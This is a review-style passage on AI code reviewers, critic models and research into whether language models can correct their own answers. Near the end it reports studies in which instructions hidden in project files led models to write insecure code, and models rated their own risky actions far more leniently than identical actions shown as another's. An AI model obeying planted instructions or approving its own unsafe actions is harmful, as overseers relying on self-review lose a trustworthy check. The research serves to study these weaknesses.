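CriticGPT was a research model that reviewed short answers. Software companies now run AI reviewers on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole code repository and run programs. OpenAI uses it on all its internal pull requests, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external ones a day.

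OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as the chance that it is correct times the loss it would prevent, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 20 through lost trust and needless changes. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should not make it. If the bug would waste ten hours, even a 5% chance justifies the comment.

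Developers need something different from a critic used to train a generator. Trębacz and colleagues argue that such a critic should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. They advise against using one critic for both purposes.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% on human-written pull requests and 46% on those written entirely by Codex. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation available. Trębacz and colleagues still judge it similarly effective on both kinds of code.

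The gap matters because the Codex reviewer and generator are the same underlying model with different tasks, so OpenAI's system is a dedicated reviewer but not a separate critic. A reviewer prone to the same errors as the generator should do worse on the generator's code, as this one did. But there are other possible explanations. For example, Codex may already have fixed its more obvious bugs, or its users may pay less attention to comments. The test also used known bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had found, so it excluded any that both versions would miss.

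Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. Anthropic uses it on nearly every internal pull request. The share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The under-1% figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because OpenAI's measure counts an ignored comment against the reviewer and Anthropic's does not. Neither figure measures precision, because an engineer can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

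These figures also leave out the bugs that the reviewer missed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rare estimate of how many a reviewer misses. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that having Claude review every code change would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had got past the existing checks, so catching a third would be valuable, but the reviewer would still have missed most. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, so a Claude reviewer mostly examines work by Claude models. Google's coding agent Jules has a similar arrangement, in which a built-in critic reviews every proposed change before the agent finishes (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*).

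Developers may accept a larger share of a reviewer's comments when the reviewer has a narrower job. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a tool that looks only for security problems. During a week on one production line, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% on Java.

Critics look much worse in tests with a fixed list of known issues. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), four of the review tools had a precision below 10%. Llama-Reviewer, a model trained specifically to review code, made 4.9 comments on average, of which 4.7 were false alarms by the benchmark's standard. This older model is much weaker than today's, but its results show that specialised training does not guarantee a usable critic.

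Some of the disagreement comes from how hard it is to judge a review. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), experienced software engineers labelled review comments and described the work as complex and time-consuming. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a 2025 talk about OpenAI's Codex reviewer, Trębacz recalled several comments on her own code that she had thought were wrong. It took her an hour's investigation to find that Codex was right, and an engineer with less time would have rejected the comments.

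### Costs of a separate critic

False alarms take time to check, and they can also mislead the people checking them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people rating ChatGPT's answers sometimes made mistakes after reading about bugs that the critic, CriticGPT, had invented. Training the generator on those ratings may pass on the critic's errors. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could replace varied human mistakes with new, consistent biases. When a reviewer is usually right, there is also a risk that people will treat its approval as proof that code is safe, which Trębacz says OpenAI has already begun to see.

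Training a critic also takes extra work. CriticGPT needed less computation than ChatGPT, but contractors spent several months adding bugs and comparing critiques by hand to produce its training data. That data reflected the critics and generators available at the time, and may become less useful as generators make subtler errors. Running a reviewer costs money whether or not it has separate weights. Anthropic's reviews average $15–25 each and take around 20 minutes.

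Weak critics miss most of a strong generator's errors, which may be the most serious drawback of using a separate, less capable model. In Luo and colleagues' tests, medium-sized and smaller models did about as well as chance at judging answers to mathematics and TruthfulQA questions.

A critic as large as the generator may still fall behind if it uses less computation. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a difficult programming problem without running the code. Critiques from an early CriticGPT, about the size of GPT-4, did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, but the critic produced only one critique of each. They suspect this imbalance explains the result, but they did not test whether more computation would have helped.

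A developer with the strongest model available cannot find an independent critic that is equally strong. It can use a weaker model from another developer, which may not share the generator's false beliefs but will miss errors that are too difficult for it. Or it can use a model closely related to the generator, which is more capable but may share those beliefs. OpenAI took the second option with CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer.

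## Can a prompted model correct its own answers?

A developer who has no independent critic as strong as the generator can still ask the generator to review its own answer. This takes a few extra prompts and no training. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works when the model gets no outside information, a setting called intrinsic self-correction.

### When a second pass raises accuracy

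Revision can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *s* the share of those right answers that the model spoils, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy after revision is:

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose a model answers 955 of 1,000 questions correctly. If it then changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses nine or ten, and it must correct about 21% of its 45 original errors to break even. If it had started with 500 right answers, it would only have to correct 1% of its errors.

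Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the initial accuracy equals *r*/(*r* + *s*), where *r* is the fraction of wrong answers the model corrects and *s* is the fraction of right answers it spoils. If a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones, revision helps when its initial accuracy is below about 91% and harms when it is above that.

### The 2023 result

The best-known evidence against intrinsic self-correction comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted a model for an answer, then told it to review that answer and find problems with it, and then asked it to answer again using the review. The model went through up to two rounds of review and decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

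Two of the tests were GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered every question in both, while GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 from each.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
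| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a miscalculation and changed to a wrong answer. On another problem, about gift bags for a party, it first allowed for absent guests twice and answered $18. After the same prompt, it changed to the correct answer, $24.

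Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests, but they used oracle labels to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. This sets *s* to zero in the formula, so accuracy cannot fall, and any repair raises it, even a lucky guess.

GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly. With labels, it corrected four of its nine wrong answers and finished with 195 right. Without labels, it finished with 178. If it corrected the same four, it must also have changed 17 right answers to wrong ones, or 9% of those it first got right. Even if it corrected none, it changed 13.

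Labels help even more on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its wrong answers in two rounds. GPT-3.5 with labels corrected 57% of its wrong answers.

The size of the losses depended partly on the review prompt. Asking a model to find problems implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to check whether its answer was correct, its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. But none of the three review prompts they tried on this model produced a gain. Their evidence that self-correction failed to help these models is therefore stronger than their evidence that it does harm.

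### Equal cost and equal instructions

Even a real improvement over the first answer would not show that self-correction is worth using. Answering, reviewing and answering again takes three model calls, and using those calls differently might have produced a better result.

Huang and colleagues tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds of revision (nine responses in all), accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%, and a vote over only three scored 82.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate helps because it makes the copies' answers more consistent, as a vote does, not because the copies correct one another.

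Voting works only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. It cannot remove an error that the model makes every time, and it is harder to apply to an essay or a code patch than to a number. Where voting does apply, a self-correction method should outperform it.

A fair test of self-correction needs an initial prompt that states the task's requirements as clearly as the feedback prompt does. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The initial prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. In the original experiment, feedback and revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues explicitly asked for every concept in the initial prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt. Adding Self-Refine's feedback and revision then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

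Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere. In Self-Refine, some example answers in the initial prompt were wrong for the task, while the examples for later steps were appropriate. In *Constitutional AI*, the first prompt did not ask the model to avoid harmful answers. Omitting that instruction is sensible for producing training data, but it does not test whether a model can improve on its best attempt. They apply the same principle to outside information, so if a critic may search the web, the generator should be able to search it before answering.

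They also ask researchers who claim that self-correction fails to test it fairly, using strong review prompts. Many studies, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple ones.

### Which step fails

Huang and colleagues attribute their results to models' inability to judge their own reasoning. An experiment by Tyen and colleagues supports this explanation. PaLM 2 Unicorn redid its solutions from the first mistake, whose location was already known, and the results showed that a model can often repair an error once the error has been located.

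Even when the location of an error is known, revision can make a right answer wrong. On the puzzles about shuffled objects, the method repaired 44% of wrong answers but spoiled 7% of right ones, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. At these rates, revision improves accuracy only for a model that starts below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 7% is only three of 45 right answers, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 87%.

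Tyen and colleagues also tested how accurate the error locations must be by replacing some of them with wrong ones. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers repaired exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once about 60–70% of the locations were correct, which is more than the 53% that GPT-4 located correctly. Having a model judge each step separately found more mistakes but also caused more false alarms on sound solutions, probably because each extra judgement is another chance to flag an error wrongly.

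*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that hints about where an error lay made all three models it tested worse at correcting it, whereas Tyen and colleagues found that knowing the location helped. People had marked the locations by hand for most of Tyen and colleagues' tasks but did not do so for the 2026 paper, so poor hints may explain the difference.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, replaced the self-critic with a *sound verifier*, a program that always judges a solution correctly. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

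- In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that linked points had different colours.
- In Blocksworld, it had to plan a series of moves to rearrange blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld was the same problem in disguised wording.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, then either GPT-4 in a separate query or the verifier judged it. If the critic rejected the solution, GPT-4 saw the critique and its previous attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, GPT-4 received no critique and kept answering the original question until the verifier accepted a solution.

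| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier names the first error | Verifier, no critique, 15 tries | Majority vote over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

Self-critique failed at graph colouring mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate count, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its overall accuracy as a judge was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% a critic would have scored by rejecting everything. In its critiques, it also cited links that did not exist and misstated the colours of points.

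This result counts against the theory that checking an answer is easier than producing one, because graph colouring, like the Hamiltonian cycle problem, is among the problems where the theory should hold best. Stechly and colleagues suspect that language models do something closer to retrieving familiar text than to following a procedure. If so, a problem's formal difficulty would be a poor guide to how well models check answers to it.

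They also argue that the content of a critique hardly matters as long as the verifier is sound. On three of the tasks, letting GPT-4 try again without any critique worked about as well as telling it what was wrong, provided it had up to 25 tries. The critique helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the verifier identified the first error, 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong, and 72% with 25 tries and no critique.

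Self-critique succeeded on Blocksworld, beating both a single answer and a vote over 15 answers. GPT-4 wrongly rejected only 15% of correct plans there. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports the same 55% for self-critique on Blocksworld, but cautions that the model's verdicts may not account for all of the improvement.

### Kamoi and colleagues' conditions for success

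Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a prompted model, using only its own feedback, reliably improved its best first answers to general tasks. They found exceptions in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check each name on its list separately, and recalling one person's birthplace is easier than compiling the list. It is also easy to check whether a sentence contains five required words.

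They concluded that outside these cases, self-correction needs either reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program, or large-scale training on critiques. They agreed with Tyen and colleagues that models can usually revise well when given good feedback, and that the difficulty is producing it.

Their list of easily checked tasks includes the Game of 24, but GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 5% to 3% when it criticised its own answers. GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong. The condition must therefore be that the task is easy for the model itself to check.

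### What newer models can do

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that prompted models can sometimes correct their own reasoning, which refutes the general claim that they cannot. The tests also confirm that success depends heavily on the task and on the model's initial accuracy.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on SAT puzzles, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. As with graph colouring, a program can easily check a solution. All five models improved when they reviewed their answers. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. These puzzles differ from the ones GPT-4 failed on, so the results don't directly measure progress, but these models could clearly make use of the fact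 that solutions are easy to check.

Their other tests included BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table below shows some of their results and two from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model. Corr2Cause, one of Zhang's tests, contains questions about cause and effect.

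| Model and test | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (open answers) | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% | 95% | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 22% | 20.0% |
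| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 27% | 89% | 71.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27% | 91% | 92.2% |

DeepSeek V3.1's score on HLE rose by almost half when it revised its answers, a statistically significant gain, even though it abandoned 63% of its right answers. The score rose because the model had so few right answers to lose. A user would still be mistaken to trust it to recognise its errors.

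Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones at rates that were similar across its two tests. It gained seven points on one test but lost slightly on GSM8K, because its initial accuracy there was above the break-even point. The GSM8K result is less certain because a length limit cut off about half of the model's initial reasoning, and the rates might have been different if it had been able to finish.

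Zhang tried revision with 29 open models on three tests and found that it lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The results were worst on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases. Zhang also gave 11 models five review instructions for the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral instruction lowered it least. Forceful instructions to switch answers changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The instruction to find problems may have had a similar effect in 2023.

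Ease of checking also helps predict where revision works within a single benchmark. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily a solver could verify answers to each kind of BBEH task. The five models tended to gain more on tasks with higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match). They also tended to gain more on tasks that needed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54. On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, they gained little or got worse. The ratings may reflect the preferences of the models that gave them, but the pattern fits Kamoi and colleagues' conditions.

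*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (late 2025) tries to make checking easier by having the model go through its plan one action at a time, stating the current situation and checking whether it allows the next action. Stechly and colleagues used an outside program to do roughly the same check.

### Why false criticism still matters

When self-correction fails, the model has often criticised something that was correct. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that did not exist. Losses were largest on easy questions, where the models had the most correct answers to begin with.

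Stronger models can also abandon right answers when questioned. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 changed four of 20 right answers to wrong ones after a prompt asking "Are you sure?", while several weaker models changed none. Twenty answers are too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if a model did change 20% of its right answers to wrong ones, revision would lower its accuracy whenever it started above 83%, even if it corrected every error.

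A critic that approves every answer raises no false alarms but also corrects no errors. Zhang had OLMo-3-7B, another small open model, decide whether to keep or change its GSM8K answers. The model changed none of them, although about 60% were wrong. It often gave no clear verdict, in which case the procedure kept the original answer by default.

Zhang also tried to choose in advance which answers to revise, using a small classifier based on signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while selective revision raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier kept the first answers and missed a gain of almost 28 points from revising them. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records do not establish that the test data were independent of the training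 data. The method is not purely intrinsic, because the classifier learned from questions with known answers.

### Correction during the first answer

Reasoning models can correct themselves before they answer, which complicates the dispute because experimenters still count the result as a first answer. If a second pass then brings only a small gain, the model may have already made the corrections it can. Stav and colleagues offer this as one explanation for Gemini's modest improvements outside SAT.

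*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes tests in which researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning and let the models continue. All the models, including those not advertised as reasoning models, recovered from some of the errors, but only the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have little or no self-correction blind spot, which is a tendency to miss errors in their own turn that they would correct in a user's.

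A model may recover from an inserted error more easily than it finds one that it produced itself and kept. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged its own flawed reasoning only 17.3% of the time. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including reasoning models, longer attempts at self-correction tend to be less accurate. Length may not be the cause, since harder questions probably lead to longer attempts.

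The errors that remain after good reasoning may also be the hardest to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the strongest of three models, from DeepSeek, corrected 17% of its errors, while the two weaker models corrected theirs at 1.6 to 1.7 times that rate. The paper attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors. However, DeepSeek's model made only 30 errors, so the 17% figure is based on about five corrections.

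### What result would settle the dispute

The recent gains leave Huang and colleagues' question about computation open, because Stav and colleagues compared revised answers, which took two or three calls, with a single first answer and did not test voting. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) suggests combining correction and voting by having a model correct each of many sampled answers and then taking a vote. If the model changes a few right answers to different wrong ones, the other answers outvote them, but a correction that it makes repeatedly can change the result.

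A decisive experiment would give a current reasoning model the same instructions and the same total computation in three conditions. In the first, the model would use all of it on a longer first attempt. In the second, it would write several independent answers and choose among them by a vote or its own judgement. In the third, it would answer, criticise the answer and revise it. In some revision runs, the model would instead receive a critique of a different answer, to test whether the content of the critique matters or whether being asked to try again is enough.

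The test would need both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check, and it would need far more than GPT-4's nine errors. Suppose a model first answers 95% of questions correctly, then corrects 20% of its wrong answers and changes 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise by about half a percentage point, and researchers would need roughly 4,000 questions for an 80% chance of distinguishing that gain from chance.

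If self-critique outperformed both a longer first attempt and a vote among several answers on tasks with no easy check, Huang and colleagues' conclusion would no longer hold for current models. If it did so only on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as SAT, Kamoi and colleagues' conditions would still describe where to use it. If a longer first attempt or a vote did as well on every task, the extra computation would be enough to explain the gains that Stav and colleagues found.

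## Does the same model judge better in a fresh session?

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's, and a researcher can put the same words under either label. In most self-correction experiments, the model reviewed an answer labelled as its own turn. Some researchers think this placement is a large part of why models miss their own errors. On their view, a model often has the knowledge to recognise its error, but it judges text in its own turn leniently or doesn't judge it at all. If so, the same model might judge the answer better in a fresh session.

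Fresh-session review applies this idea by putting the model's answer in the user's turn of a new conversation. It requires one more call but no second model. How much it helps depends on how many of its own errors the model could detect if they appeared in a different context.

### One error in two positions

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) is designed to separate errors that a model cannot recognise from errors that it could recognise but leaves uncorrected. Each test item contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1. In one condition, the wrong answer is in the user's message and the model replies to it. In the other, it is in the model's own turn, as though the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. Tsui counts how often the model reaches the right answer.

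The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of the model's success that disappears when the error moves into its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's turn but only 28% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Tsui found a similar average, 64.5%, for 14 open models without extended reasoning. The table shows how often those models reached the right answer on his three sets of questions.

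| Errors | In the model's turn | In the user's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 wrong answers to trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school word problems with an inserted mistake | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder mathematics solutions with mistakes that language models had really made | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes, but individual scores vary widely. When the model's own turn contained a trivial error, Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer 97.6% of the time and Qwen3-14B did so 0.4% of the time. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

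Because the blind spot is a ratio, a model can have a large one even if it corrects few of the errors in the user's turn. On the hardest questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it corrected only 18% of the errors in the user's turn and 2% of those in its own.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents working on school mathematics. They rarely corrected a wrong claim explicitly when it appeared in their own reasoning, but commonly did so when the identical claim came from a user, a tool or a stored memory.

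### What "Wait" changes

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the harder problems. The models received no further training and no information about the error, so they must already have been able to correct many of these errors.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in datasets that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The median example contains none of these words in five datasets for ordinary chat models, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets of reasoning models' output. A model trained on few examples of self-correction may rarely correct itself.

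To test this explanation, he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, though most of the test questions were, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself and little or no new mathematics. The blind spot is measured as a ratio, so part of the drop came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, which happened on two of the three sets. Most of the drop came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors. On the word problems, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 2% to 36%.

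Some of the blind spot may arise simply because nothing prompts the model to keep writing, rather than because it judges its own work leniently. When the wrong answer is in the user's message, the model has to reply, and the answer is the obvious thing to write about. When the wrong answer is at the end of the model's own turn, the model can stop, as it does in Tsui's example about 1 + 1. Adding "Wait" would give it an unfinished sentence to continue.

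Every item in these tests contains an error, so they also can't measure how often adding "Wait" or moving the answer to the user's turn leads a model to abandon a right answer. The harm from these false alarms can outweigh the benefit, as it did for GPT-4 in Huang and colleagues' tests.

### Evidence from inside the model

Tsui also looked for the cause of the blind spot inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called *activations*. He recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the differences across errors. He then subtracted multiples of this average from the activations while the model processed errors in its own turn. If the difference affects correction, this *steering* should make the model treat its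 own error more like a user's.

On the word problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's turn. A shift of the same size in a random direction left accuracy below 3%. The average difference came from the word problems alone, but steering with it also helped Llama on the other two sets. On the trivial questions, accuracy peaked at 48.6% and then fell to 27.3% as the steering got stronger.

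This is good evidence that these two models represent the position of an error internally and that the representation affects whether they correct it. It does not show that the models have a sense of having written the text, because changing the label also changes where the text comes in the exchange, and Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the two. "Wait" barely moved the activations in the steering direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

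### Errors that the models really made

The 64.5% average comes from errors that someone else inserted into the models' turns. Tsui chose this design because a model that misses its own error may not know enough to correct it, and he wanted cases where the model had shown that it did. He notes that the figure therefore does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

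He ran a separate test on natural errors, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. He collected errors that each model had made and left uncorrected in its own turn, then presented them to the same model in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 9.9% of its own errors on one collection of mathematics problems, compared with 65.2% of the errors inserted into school word problems. The collection was harder, but difficulty probably explains only part of the gap, because excluding the olympiad-level problems raised the correction rate only from 9.9% to 12.4%.

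The blind-spot formula is uninformative for these errors. Tsui selected errors that the models had not corrected in their own turns, so accuracy there is zero by definition, and the formula would give a blind spot of 100% whether a model corrected 4% or 90% of its errors when they were presented from outside.

He interprets the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. This minimum may be too high, because he counts any right final answer as a correction, and a model can get one by solving the problem again without noticing what was wrong. To rule this out, he would have needed to know how often the models got the right answer on a second attempt without seeing the first.

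It is unclear what went wrong in the remaining cases, about nine-tenths or more of the total. The model may have lacked the knowledge, because it held a false belief or could not solve the problem, or it may have had the knowledge but gone along with what the user seemed to believe. The user's message contained only the question and the wrong answer, so directly asking the model to look for errors might have caught more of them. Much more capable models might also recognise a larger share of their own errors, though they would make different ones.

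### When the user asks for a rating

Khullar and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a review. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions, such as code patches, for correctness or risk. The action appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's turn of a new conversation. They define *self-attribution bias* as the tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. This differs from preferring one's own answer to a rival's, because the action being rated stays the same.

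To test judgements of correctness, the researchers had models write patches for reported bugs in real software projects, then ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked. They chose bugs that a weaker model, Llama-70B, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be plausible. The AUROC was 0.99 when the patch was judged in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. The chance that a failing patch outranked a working one (counting ties as half) therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and then 11%.

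Unlike the blind spot, this measure accounts for false alarms, because the raters saw both working and failing patches. The AUROC fell because the models raised their ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones.

The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison. In the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the rater throughout. The case for a fresh session holds either way, because Khullar and colleagues describe the 0.99 baseline as on-policy, so the model was rating its own code in the new conversation too.

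The inconsistency matters more for a second finding. When another model had written the code, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the code appeared in the rater's own turn. If the caption is right, a different model did the rating here, which could explain some of the difference from 0.92 and 0.89. But a wider comparison of many rater-generator pairs also found that ratings rose most when a model judged its own work.

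Self-attribution bias also affected judgements of risk. In one test, researchers hid instructions in a project's files to get models to write insecure code. The models were five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when the conversation presented it as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 in its own conversation. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

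Merely telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. When the patch was in a user's message, a model's average rating usually varied by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, another model or nobody. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports a similar result for misleading advice. GPT-4o-mini abandoned a right answer in 26.6% of cases when a wrong draft was attributed to a teammate, 25.0% when it was attributed to an unverified tool and 28.1% when no source was given. Without a draft, it did so in 1.6% of cases. With only 64 questions, the test could have missed small effects of the source. Still, someone who opens a fresh session probably does not need to hide who wrote the answer.

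### Why the studies disagree about inserted text

Tsui found that models had a large blind spot for errors they had not written. Khullar and colleagues found that, for code, self-attribution bias was often weak or absent when the model had not written the text. If a model is lenient toward everything in its own turn, both studies should have found a strong effect.

However, the two studies asked the models to do different things. Tsui gave no instruction to check, so his models had to start a correction unprompted. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, which may have the same effect as "Wait" by making the model look again. Once it looks, it may judge inserted text fairly but remain lenient towards text it really wrote. Neither study tests this explanation, but it would also account for their different results with reasoning models. These models have learned to question a step without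 being asked, which helps on Tsui's test but doesn't necessarily make them stricter when asked to rate their own work.

Results for inserted text also vary within the study by Khullar and colleagues. In scenarios about phishing emails and other hazards of using a computer, the researchers supplied every action, yet models tended to rate the risk lower when the action appeared in their own turn. With responses to ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were harsher on average. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

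A model can treat its own text differently from inserted text only if it can detect some difference between them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants recognise and react to their own generations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test this in eight models by asking them whether someone had inserted words into their earlier turns. If inserted text reads unlike the model's usual writing, the model may treat it less as its own, even though it is labelled as the model's.

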